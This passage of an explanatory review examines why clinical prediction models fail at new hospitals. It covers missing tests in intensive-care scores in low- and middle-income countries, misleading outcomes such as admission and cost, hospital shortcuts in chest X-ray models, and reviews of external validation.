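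Multiple imputation also assumes that, among patients whose other results are the same, those with a missing value are no sicker than those with a known one. This assumption is hardest to check when nobody in a country has the measurement. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, a study of Covid-19 models in poorer countries, had to estimate some predictors that were missing for every patient in a country from patients elsewhere. The method also needs a database and a statistician, so it is little help to a doctor who wants an immediate score for one patient.

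### Intensive-care scores in low- and middle-income countries

Haniffa and colleagues reviewed studies up to March 2017 in countries the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income. They found 50 studies in 19 countries, with a total of 114 evaluations of existing scores. Only 17 of the studies mentioned missing values. Of these, nine excluded patients with missing values, five filled in normal values, and two used both methods.

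The scores ranked patients better than they estimated risk. The AUROC was 0.7 or higher in about 89% of the evaluations that reported one. Calibration was good in just under 60% of the evaluations where it was assessed, and it was not assessed in more than a quarter of evaluations.

Even 60% is probably too high. Most of the studies used the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups patients by predicted risk and compares predicted with observed deaths in each group. A low p-value indicates a mismatch, but a small study often doesn't produce one even when the predictions are poor. Only ten evaluations combined an AUROC of at least 0.9 with good calibration. Three of the ten tested scores that researchers had already recalibrated to local patients, and another found an AUROC of exactly 1 in a study of 60 patients.

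Studies that filled in missing values with normal ones reported higher AUROCs than studies that excluded patients with missing values. The AUROC was at least 0.8 in 13 of 16 evaluations that used normal values and in 4 of 12 that excluded patients. The comparison is weak because the hospitals and patients differed. A plausible reason for the difference is that doctors skipped some tests because they rightly thought the patients were well enough not to need them, and scoring those patients as low-risk improves the ranking. Filling in normal values doesn't help with sick patients whose values are missing. Calibration was good in only 41% of the evaluations that used normal values.

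Missing tests are one of several problems with scores such as APACHE II. APACHE II also uses the reason for admission, and the categories in such scores may not suit illnesses that are more common in low- and middle-income countries, such as dengue, malaria, snakebite and organophosphate (pesticide) poisoning.

### A score built from the tests that hospitals have

The TropICS study followed 3,855 patients in 21 intensive-care units in India, Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka. Their records usually included measurements that need only a nurse and simple equipment, but often lacked those that need a laboratory.

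| Measurement at admission | Patients with a value |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 92% |
| Glasgow Coma Scale | 88% |
| Breathing rate | 71% |
| Blood urea | 50% |
| Haemoglobin | 48% |
| Bilirubin | 33% |
| Acidity of the blood (pH) | 13% |
| Creatinine | 13% |
| Arterial oxygen | 11% |

Only 15% of patients had a full set of APACHE II values. Haniffa and colleagues therefore built three models from measurements that these hospitals could more often make. The simplest used breathing rate, emergency surgery and the Glasgow Coma Scale, and had an AUROC of about 0.7. TropICS added blood pressure, urea and haemoglobin, and had an AUROC of 0.77. A third model, later called e-TropICS, left out emergency surgery but included whether the patient was on a ventilator or on vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Its AUROC was about 0.82. On the same dataset, APACHE II had an AUROC of 0.71 and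 was very poorly calibrated. Age, a standard input to such scores, did not differ significantly between patients who died and patients who survived.

The new models had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers fitted them to these patients and corrected for overfitting only by resampling the same data. APACHE II was developed elsewhere and was calculated mostly from assumed normal values. In a published exchange about the study, *Developing a feasible and valid scoring system for critically ill patients* (Shrestha, Haniffa and colleagues, 2018) points out that the missing values may explain APACHE II's weak result, and that the two laboratory tests in TropICS were available for only half the patients. Because TropICS required complete records, it was based on 1,130 of the 3,855 patients. Although the study covered four countries, 59% of its patients came from a single unit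 in India.

Tirupakuzhi Vijayaraghavan, Priyadarshini and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of a simplified risk prediction model*, later tested e-TropICS on 2,062 admissions from a new Indian registry. The admissions came from seven units, six of them in private hospitals, and none of the seven had supplied the model's training data. The AUROC was 0.83, as good as in the original study, but the average predicted risk of death was 29% and only 10% of patients died. Missing data can explain little of these results, because urea was recorded for 89% of patients and everything else the model needed was recorded for at least 97%.

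The researchers suggest that the lower death rate, compared with 28% in the original study, explains much of the poor calibration. The treatment variables may also contribute, because being on a ventilator multiplies the predicted odds of death by about four. A patient who needs a ventilator when none is free therefore gets a much lower predicted risk than if they were on one, although their real risk is surely higher. Haniffa and colleagues had kept treatments out of TropICS because their use varies so much with resources and local habits. The registry test did not directly evaluate TropICS, the version better suited to poorly equipped hospitals.

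Scores with simpler inputs can still perform differently between countries. *Evaluation of the SMS-ICU score for multicontinental use* tested another short intensive-care score in registries on several continents. Few values were missing, and the overall AUROC was 0.76, but the score ranked patients less well in African and Asian settings.

### One name for different measurements

A value can be present and still be wrong for the model. The TropICS study calls one of its inputs blood urea in some places and blood urea nitrogen in others. These are two ways of reporting the same test, but urea nitrogen counts only the nitrogen in the urea, so the number is less than half as large. The typical value among survivors, 32 mg/dL, would be normal for urea and high for urea nitrogen, which suggests that the model uses urea. If a hospital entered urea nitrogen instead, the imaginary patient's 150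 would become 70, and the predicted risk would drop from 32% to 23% without any warning.

Yes-or-no items can also be recorded in reverse. The original TropICS paper lists vasopressor use in 64% of patients who died and 91% of survivors, which is implausible because doctors give vasopressors to the sickest patients. When Tirupakuzhi Vijayaraghavan and colleagues reprinted the data, the figures were 36% and 9%, which are the original percentages subtracted from 100%. The first table had apparently counted the patients who did not receive the drug. A hospital that copied this coding into its software would raise the predicted risk for patients not on vasopressors instead of those on them.

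The way staff keep records also affects severity scores. Dutch intensive-care units send their registry data from electronic records, while trained collectors in the African and Asian network gather data daily from paper or electronic notes. Many severity scores use the worst value in 24 hours, and a monitor that stores blood pressure every few minutes will record a brief drop that a nurse writing it down every four hours would miss. The patient on the monitor would then score as sicker than an equally ill patient whose readings were written down by the nurse.

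Rashan and colleagues converted both sources to a common data format but still could not run the same program on both. The format has separate codes for white cell counts done by machine and by hand, and earlier illnesses can be stored in different tables. The Dutch registry recorded the reason for admission in APACHE's own categories, while the other network used a general medical vocabulary, so the researchers had to translate each separately before calculating risk.

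Signs that a health worker judges by eye are especially hard to standardise. Researchers in northern Malawi recorded nasal flaring, a sign of laboured breathing, in 43% of children with pneumonia in 2016 and in 17% in 2022–23. Recorded chest indrawing, in which the lower chest wall pulls inwards with each breath, rose from 34% to 49%. The children may have had different illnesses, or the staff may have had different training, but a model that uses these signs would give the same predictions in either case.

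### Hospital admission as a measure of illness

The study of those Malawian children also shows how an outcome can depend on more than illness. In *Prediction of hospitalisation in young children with pneumonia in Malawi*, Staunton, Makrooni and colleagues (2026) developed a model to help primary-care workers decide which children to refer. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 2,053 children aged two months to five years at nine health centres, then tested it on 456 children seen at two centres in 2016. The outcome was admission to hospital or death within seven days, but only one child died, so in practice the model predicts admission.

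The AUROC was 0.95 in cross-validation on the training children and 0.87 in the test children, compared with 0.58 to 0.66 for the World Health Organization's severity criteria and four existing scores. This comparison overstates the new model's advantage, because the four scores were designed to predict death among children already in hospital. The new model's predicted risks were somewhat too high. When it predicted a 50% risk, the actual risk estimated from the researchers' fitted curve was 42%.

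Whether the model overestimated or underestimated risk depended on how the researchers handled missing data. Most of the test children lacked at least one value, which the researchers filled in from the five most similar children. When they repeated the analysis with only the 104 test children who had complete records, the AUROC hardly changed, at 0.86, but a predicted risk of 50% now corresponded to an observed risk of about 68%.

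Staunton and colleagues acknowledge the larger difficulty that admission is subjective and depends on the health system, the health worker and the family. Suppose that 100 equally ill children visit each of two clinics. One clinic is beside a hospital, which admits 80 of them. The other is a day's journey from a hospital, and only 40 families make the trip. For the same illness, a model trained at the second clinic would predict half the risk of admission that a model trained at the first would. It would still be perfectly calibrated at the second clinic, because half as many children are admitted from there.

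Some of the model's inputs could carry this kind of information. The type of stove in the child's home was among the more important predictors. Smoke from a stove can harm a child's lungs, but the type of stove also reflects how poor the family is, and so perhaps whether they can afford the trip to hospital. The model could have a high AUROC whether the stove predicts the outcome through smoke or through poverty.

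The problem could grow with use. The Malawian team is working to build the model into the health ministry's record system for community health workers, where it could retrain on new data. If health workers refer children because the model rates them as high risk, those referrals will enter the next round of training data, and the model may learn to predict admission habits instead of illness. Staunton and colleagues suggest recording what the health worker intended to do before seeing the prediction. They also suggest predicting deterioration, measured by return visits, long hospital stays or a move to more intensive care. These outcomes would be an improvement, but each still depends on access to care, because a child whose family cannot afford a second visit will look the same in the data as a child who recovered.

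Some Covid-19 models predict admission to intensive care, which cannot happen where there is no free bed. APACHE II predicts death before leaving hospital, but many studies in LMICs record only whether the patient left intensive care alive. Units that are short of beds may discharge patients early, and those who then die on an ordinary ward count as survivors. TropICS has the same weakness, because death in intensive care was the only outcome its developers could collect.

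The definition of a disease also determines which patients enter a study. The Malawian researchers used the World Health Organization's definition of pneumonia, which requires a cough or difficulty breathing, plus fast breathing or chest indrawing. This definition catches most cases but also includes children with other illnesses. A model tested where doctors confirm pneumonia with an X-ray would predict outcomes for a different group of children.

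### Health-care cost as a measure of need

A well-known example of a misleading outcome comes from the United States. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, because sicker people usually cost more and insurers record costs carefully.

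The researchers examined 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the scheme if they scored in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score because they cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers point to other barriers, including transport, work, childcare, distrust of doctors and discrimination.

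Counting recorded illnesses can miss undiagnosed ones in patients who see doctors less often, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia. In a simulation that removed the gap in chronic illness, the share of patients above the cut-off who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

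Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the choice of outcome mattered by training new models in the same way on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illnesses. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers to combine predicted cost with predicted illness, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

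*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* notes that a standard validation would have found nothing wrong, because cost was easy to measure and the program predicted it well. Newer methods are designed to detect such problems before anyone builds a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness as outcomes, and reports that data from 1,024 patients, 3% of what was available, were enough to identify the least biased one. Such a comparison can only identify a better outcome if someone has recorded it.

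### Which of these faults recalibration can repair

Recalibration adjusts predicted risks to local outcomes without changing how patients are ranked by risk. It suits errors that affect all patients in a similar way. The e-TropICS model in India is a good candidate, because it ranked patients well but overestimated their risk on average. In Thailand, recalibrating three intensive-care scores, including SAPS 3, improved their poor calibration and left their high AUROCs unchanged.

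Recalibration cannot recover a missing test result. Suppose two patients both have a predicted risk of 11%. One has normal blood tests, and the prediction is right. The other is the imaginary patient with failing kidneys and no test results, whose real risk is 32%. If a hospital has equal numbers of each, recalibration will raise the predicted risk to about 22% for all of them, which matches the average but is too high for the first group and too low for the second. The hospital needs either the test or a model that doesn't use it, which is why researchers in Vietnam cut down the list of inputs to a British Covid-19 model. Dropping an input helps only if the remaining ones are available. *Pediatric prognostic models predicting inhospital child mortality in resource‐limited settings* found that arm circumference, a tape-measure check for malnutrition, was missing for almost half the children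 eligible for a study evaluating one pneumonia score.

Recalibration is also unsuitable for correcting a mistake in units. Entering urea nitrogen as urea lowers the predicted risk by nine percentage points for the patient with failing kidneys but barely changes it for someone with healthy ones, so no single adjustment can correct both. Once someone notices the mistake, converting the units before the data reach the model fixes it completely.

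Recalibration does not fix a model whose outcome is a misleading measure of illness. In the American program, Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, so the program was already well calibrated to the outcome its developers had chosen. In Malawi, recalibrating to local admissions would fit the model more closely to the number of beds and the distance to the hospital. To fix either model, the developers would have to choose an outcome that reflects illness better, collect data on it and retrain the model.

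## How models learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease

A model can fail at a new hospital even when every measurement is correct and the outcome is a sound measure of illness. Training strengthens any pattern that helps predict the outcome, including shortcuts, which are signals, such as a scanner mark, that predict the outcome in the training data without reflecting the patient's disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, hospital workflows and demographic imbalances among the sources of shortcuts in medical images. When researchers pool data from hospitals with different disease rates, the hospital becomes a shortcut.

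### How the hospital alone can raise the AUROC

Suppose researchers pool chest X-rays from two hospitals with 1,000 patients each. Pneumonia affects 360 patients at Hospital A and 40 at Hospital B. Each hospital prints its own style of label in the corner of the image. A model that uses only the label assigns everyone at Hospital A a risk of 36% and everyone at Hospital B a risk of 4%.

The AUROC compares each of the 400 patients who have pneumonia with each of the 1,600 who don't.

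| Patient with pneumonia | Patient without pneumonia | Share of all pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Hospital B | 54% | Right order |
| Same hospital | Same hospital | 42% | Tie |
| Hospital B | Hospital A | 4% | Wrong order |

Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75, although the model uses no information about anyone's lungs. It is also well calibrated at both hospitals. But within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. At a third hospital, where the label is different or missing, the model has no useful information.

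Real models use some signs of disease as well as shortcuts. Suppose this one also uses the appearance of the lungs and achieves an AUROC of 0.70 within each hospital, but still ranks every patient from Hospital A above every patient from Hospital B. Its pooled AUROC is then 0.54 + 0.42 × 0.70, or about 0.83. A third hospital could reasonably expect an AUROC near 0.70.

### Pneumonia X-rays from three US institutions

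Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed this effect in real data in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from an Indiana University network. Pneumonia was present in 1.2% of the NIH images, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's and 1.0% of Indiana's. They trained the same deep-learning network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. They tested each version on patients left out of training, and used the Indiana images only for testing.

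| Training data | AUROC at NIH | AUROC at Mount Sinai | AUROC for both pooled | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained model had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 within the two hospitals in the pool. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861. If each pooled test patient with pneumonia is paired with each patient without it, then in roughly three-quarters of the pairs the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the other was at NIH. A model that scored every Mount Sinai image higher than every NIH image, and ranked patients within each hospital as well as the joint model did, would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.93. This matches the observed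 figure, which suggests that the joint model ranked the images in nearly the same way.

The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana therefore mostly reflects inflation in the 0.931. Pooling did not visibly harm the model, which had a higher AUROC at Indiana than either single-hospital version. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885. Internal AUROC was significantly higher than external AUROC in three of five comparisons. Neither single-hospital model did significantly worse at Indiana than at the hospital where it was trained.

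Zech and colleagues trained another network solely to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It correctly labelled 99.95% of NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because much of the rest of the image also identified the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% probability. Differences in exposure, processing or file compression may leave traces throughout an image.

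Shortcuts can exist inside one hospital too. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken in inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The researchers later found that the two areas used scanners from different manufacturers and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency ones, so the make of scanner weakly predicted pneumonia.

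### Changing the disease rates on purpose

The three institutions differed in many ways besides their pneumonia rates, so Zech and colleagues ran an experiment that changed only the rates. They drew five training groups, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the two hospitals differed from group to group.

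| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC for both pooled | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the model performed about as well at Indiana as on the pooled images. As the rates moved apart, the pooled AUROC rose and the Indiana AUROC fell. The rise is good evidence that unequal rates inflate the pooled result. The fall is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap (0.55 to 0.73 for the lowest Indiana AUROC and 0.65 to 0.82 for the one with equal rates). If it is real, the model had come to rely partly on the hospital in place of real signs of pneumonia.

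Part of the original gap in pneumonia rates came from the labels. Software labelled Mount Sinai's images from the radiologists' reports, and it counted an image as positive even if the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Most of the hospital's images were also portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while Indiana's were all of outpatients. The joint model may therefore have learned differences in report wording and illness severity as well as in disease.

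### Later work on chest X-rays

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, confirmed that the source of an X-ray is easy to detect. They trained a network to sort images by source, using four public collections from Boston, Stanford, the NIH and a Spanish hospital. It recognised about 90% of the Stanford images and at least 99.9% of the others. Some of the differences it detected may come from how each collection's owners resized and processed the files before release, and would not be present in images straight from the hospital's scanner.

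They also trained seven network designs on each collection to detect five conditions and normal images, then tested them on the other collections. One design trained on the Spanish images had an average AUROC of 0.944 on that collection, but 0.814 on the NIH images, 0.646 on Stanford's and 0.578 on Boston's. No design performed well on every collection. A few networks did perform well on another collection, including one trained on Stanford's images that did better on the Spanish images (0.880) than on Stanford's (0.816).

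Those losses do not show that the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut, because each network trained on a single collection and knowing which collection an image came from could not have helped it predict disease. Inaccurate labels are another likely cause. Software had extracted most of the labels from written reports, and two radiologists who checked a sample often disagreed with the labels.

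Some shortcuts also work at nearly every hospital. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which shows up on an X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that when Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a network trained on NIH images, its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed, so the lower figure matters more in an emergency department. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that relies on common medical practice may pass a test at another hospital and still be of little use.

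Newer image models still have this problem. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) examined a pneumothorax classifier built on a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images. On a test set balanced so that drains gave no information about whether a patient had pneumothorax, the classifier's risks were too high for patients with drains and too low for those without. The paper treats this as a prevalence problem, because a model that is well calibrated to its training data has to give higher risks to the group in which pneumothorax is more common. Its proposed remedy, which calibrates the groups as if they had equal prevalence, outperformed the existing methods in the paper's experiments.

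### Traces of the hospital in health records

Electronic records also reflect how a hospital works, including which tests doctors order and how often nurses take measurements. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of lactate, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. If nobody ordered the test, an analyst may enter −1 because the software needs a number. The lactate column then also indicates whether a doctor was worried. Shahin and colleagues cite evidence that, for most common blood tests, the presence and timing of an order predict three-year survival independently of the result.

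Clinicians' orders may not mean the same thing elsewhere, because ordering habits vary between clinicians and regions, as *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* notes. Models still use them as predictors. For example, the first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders.

Sharafutdinov, Bhat and colleagues (2022), in *Application of convex hull analysis for the evaluation of data heterogeneity*, tested how well ordinary intensive-care data identify the hospital they came from. They compared ventilated patients at three German hospitals with patients in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. For each patient, they used the first-day medians of 21 routine measurements, such as arterial oxygen and breathing rate. They then trained classifiers to identify which of two hospitals a patient came from. The AUROC was at least 0.94 for every pair of hospitals,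 and above 0.99 when one of the pair was MIMIC-III. The task was probably easier than it should have been, because the researchers filled each missing value with that hospital's own median, and a classifier can use that repeated number to identify the hospital.

Models sometimes transferred well even between hospitals that were easy to tell apart. The researchers trained a model at each hospital to identify acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The model from one German hospital had an AUROC of 0.94 on that hospital's data, which fell by 0.26 on MIMIC-III. More than half of that fall probably reflects a harder task, since a model trained on MIMIC-III reached only 0.79 there. The MIMIC-III model performed almost as well in Germany as it did on MIMIC-III.

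The researchers attribute this to the wider range of patients in MIMIC-III. They plotted patients on two measurements at a time, drew a boundary around one hospital's patients and counted how many from another hospital fell inside it. Nearly all the German patients fell inside the MIMIC-III boundaries, but fewer MIMIC-III patients fell inside the German ones. The MIMIC-III training data therefore already included patients like those in Germany. Differences in diagnostic coding between the countries may also have contributed.

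### How often and when staff take measurements

In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) separated what measurements show about a patient from when and how often staff took them. The models used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital. Pike trained them on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-III database, then tested them on 21,682 later patients there and on 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals in the eICU database. Each row below adds to the inputs in the row above it.

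| Inputs | AUROC, later patients at the same hospital | AUROC, 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus trends, severity and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus timing and frequency of measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends in a patient's condition improved predictions both in Boston and elsewhere. The timing and frequency of measurements gave a small gain in Boston and no clear gain elsewhere. When Pike gave every hospital equal weight, adding timing and frequency made predictions slightly worse on log loss, a penalty that increases as a model gives a lower probability to what happened. It also made the model more sensitive to losing recent measurements. Relative to deleting the same number of measurements at random, deleting the last 12 hours of them worsened log loss over four times as much with timing and frequency included as without.

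The timing and frequency of measurements were more useful when the training data came from many hospitals. They improved models trained on eICU both at hospitals left out of training and in Boston, even after Pike cut the training group to 7,762 patients. Adding more Boston patients to the original training data produced no clear gain at the other hospitals. Pike suggests that varied measurement habits matter more than the number of patients, but other differences between the databases could explain the result.

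Restricting a model to familiar measurements may not be enough to make it work at other hospitals. *When Validation Fails* (2025) tested a blood-pressure model from MIMIC-III on eICU, using only 16 inputs that had the same definitions in both databases and no missing values. Its predictions at the new hospitals were worse than guessing the average blood pressure for everyone (an R² of −0.115, where 0 matches that guess and 1 is perfect). The model was already weak on MIMIC-III, with an R² of 0.248 in the main analysis.

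### Why a random split hides the fault

Researchers with data from several hospitals often set aside a random fifth of all patients for testing. Every hospital then has patients in both the training and test data. In the imaginary example, the label in the corner predicts pneumonia as well in the test images as in the training images, so a model that relies on the label still scores well. Including more patients from the same hospitals makes the inflated AUROC more precise, but no better as a guide to how the model would perform at a new hospital.

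Cross-validation that leaves out whole hospitals, or groups of hospitals, removes this advantage. Pike did this within eICU and repeated the division 20 times so that the result would not depend on which hospitals were grouped together. A simpler check is to calculate the AUROC separately for each hospital. In the pneumonia study, the overall AUROC was 0.931, but it was 0.733 at one hospital and 0.805 at the other. Checking each hospital separately would not detect a shortcut that differs between wards.

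Testing a model at a held-out hospital reveals only the shortcuts that stop working there. If patients at the new hospital had chest drains just as often, the test would not reveal that the model relies on them.

The test also can't explain a failure by itself. In an example from Shahin and colleagues, 30% of patients at one hospital and 70% at another have sepsis. At both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of the others die, and a model's high-risk flag is wrong about sepsis for one patient in ten. Among flagged patients, 68% die at the first hospital and 77% at the second, because a flagged patient at the second is more likely to have sepsis. The data would look the same if the flag were always right and survival differed because the hospitals gave different care. Shahin and colleagues prove that agreement between hospitals is not conclusive either, since differences can cancel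 out. Medical tests that hospitals perform on every patient can help, because who has a result then doesn't depend on which patients a doctor suspected were ill.

### When a local signal is worth keeping

A model used only in the hospital that built it may not need to work anywhere else. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, imagine a model that predicts which patients will catch a contagious diarrhoeal infection in hospital. It works at the hospital that built it, which has a programme to control antibiotic use, but fails at a partner hospital without one. They argue that the first hospital should keep using the model, because local practice is often highly predictive and leaving it out can make a model worse for the patients it serves. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, makes a similar case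 in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), and proposes that hospitals share methods for building local models. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) calls for repeated local testing instead of external validation.

A mark that every patient at a hospital shares can help a model set the right average risk there, but it can't help rank those patients by how sick they are. Measurement frequency differs between patients in the same ward, so it can improve the ranking, as it did slightly in Boston. Some of that gain may be of little use to staff, because they may already be worried about the patients they measure often.

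Even a useful local signal is reliable only while the practice behind it continues. Futoma and colleagues say that the hospital in their example would have to update its model if it ended the antibiotic programme. At Mount Sinai, a model that had learned to link one make of scanner with the wards could start overestimating pneumonia in emergency patients as soon as the emergency department bought the same make.

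## How much accuracy changes at other hospitals

On average, a model's AUROC falls by a few hundredths when researchers test the model at a new hospital, but the change varies between models by far more than that. Some do better at the new hospital, and others become useless. Most of the evidence comes from reviews that compare internal and external results, so it covers only the minority of models that researchers have tested elsewhere.

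### How often researchers test models elsewhere

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) found 572 studies, published before December 2023, of machine-learning models that warn intensive-care staff that a patient may soon deteriorate. Of these, 84 (14.7%) tested the model at a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. The share rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% in 2022. Rockenschaub and colleagues also looked for later papers that tested the models from studies up to 2022, and found none. External testing was about as rare in medical imaging, where *Radiology artificial intelligence* found external results in at least 77 (14%) of 535 deep-learning studies published from 2015 to 2019.

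Of the 84 intensive-care studies, 67 used MIMIC, a dataset from one Boston hospital, and 36 used only MIMIC and eICU. Fifteen studies used Chinese data and 15 used European data, but the review lists none with data from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Rockenschaub and colleagues advise researchers to test a model where they expect it to be used. A model meant for Germany would need tests at several German hospitals, and good results there would not show that it works in a country with fewer resources.

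Testing was rarer still in research on chronic kidney disease. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, reviewed 169 studies published from 2021 to 2026. Seventeen tested a model in another region or institution, and four more tested one on an independent group of patients or dataset. Twelve tested only on data held back from their own dataset, and the other 136 had no clearly identifiable separate test set. The reviewers searched only one publication database, so they may have missed some studies.

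Several of the kidney models were close to 100% accurate, mostly on small public datasets. In 122 of the 169 studies, the model identified kidney disease that patients already had, using test results from about the same time. Doctors diagnose the disease partly from those tests, so high accuracy is unsurprising and a poor guide to how well a model predicts future illness. Models that predicted a later decline generally had lower AUROCs, and some were less accurate when tested elsewhere. One model's AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.85, and another's C-index, a version of the AUROC for outcomes that occur over time, fell from 0.903 to 0.851.

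### The average loss and the spread around it

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms that diagnose disease from medical images, and 70 (81%) did at least slightly worse on external images. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* gives the full breakdown. Rockenschaub and colleagues made a similar comparison for the 82 intensive-care studies that reported an AUROC.

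| | Radiology, Yu and colleagues | Intensive care, Rockenschaub and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies published | January 2015 to April 2021 | Before December 2023 |
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | 49% | 49.5% |
| AUROC changed by less than 0.05 | 46.5% | 45% |
| AUROC rose by 0.05 or more | 4.6% | 5.5% |

The two sets of results are almost the same, although one comes from images and the other from patient records. Both describe older models. In radiology, 24% of the algorithms lost at least 0.10.

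A drop of 0.05 in AUROC can mean that a model misses about 10 more of every 100 patients who have the disease. For example, suppose that a model's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in patients with and without the disease, and that a hospital sets the threshold so that 10% of patients without the disease get a false alert. The model then finds 57% of the patients who have the disease if its AUROC is 0.85, 46% if it is 0.80, and 37% if it is 0.75.

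The average loss in intensive care was 0.037 (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052), which would reduce the 57% to 49%. Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. Rockenschaub and colleagues calculated the average with a method that gives little weight to extreme results, which is probably why the average is smaller than the 0.05 that about half the models lost. For a hospital considering a particular model, the range is more relevant than the average.

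A model can also fail seriously at a new hospital even when its AUROC falls only mildly. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a 2019 competition to predict sepsis in intensive care, in which AUROCs fell mildly at a new hospital. The organisers also used a measure that rewarded warnings between 12 hours before and three hours after sepsis began. On that measure, using the models there was worse than making no predictions. Rockenschaub and colleagues could not average such measures because too few studies reported them.

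Neither review identified which models lose the most accuracy. In intensive care, models that predicted death lost about as much as models that predicted other outcomes. The reviewers could not compare data sources because too few studies used neither MIMIC nor eICU. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic linked to the size of the loss. They are quoted in Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* as saying that they expected larger training datasets to help, but found no significant effect of dataset size or the number of institutions that supplied the data. With only 86 very different algorithms, they could have missed a real effect.

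### Newer reviews of single diseases

Recent reviews of models for particular diseases often find similar average AUROCs in internal and external tests. *Machine learning in neuroimaging for predicting H3K27M mutations in diffuse midline gliomas*, a review of programs that look for a genetic mutation in brain tumours, reports a pooled AUROC of 0.91 in internal tests and 0.88 in external ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis*, which covers an inflammatory bowel disease, reports a higher AUROC in external tests (0.87) than in internal ones (0.83).

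Such averages can be misleading because the internal and external figures often come from different models. Only six of the 30 colitis studies reported both internal and external tests. The models tested externally may have been better or had an easier task. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, which covers models that diagnose an autoimmune disease, has the same problem. Average sensitivity was 92% in the 20 studies with only internal tests and 90% in the nine with external tests. But sensitivity in a new external study would probably fall anywhere from 32% to 99% (the prediction interval).

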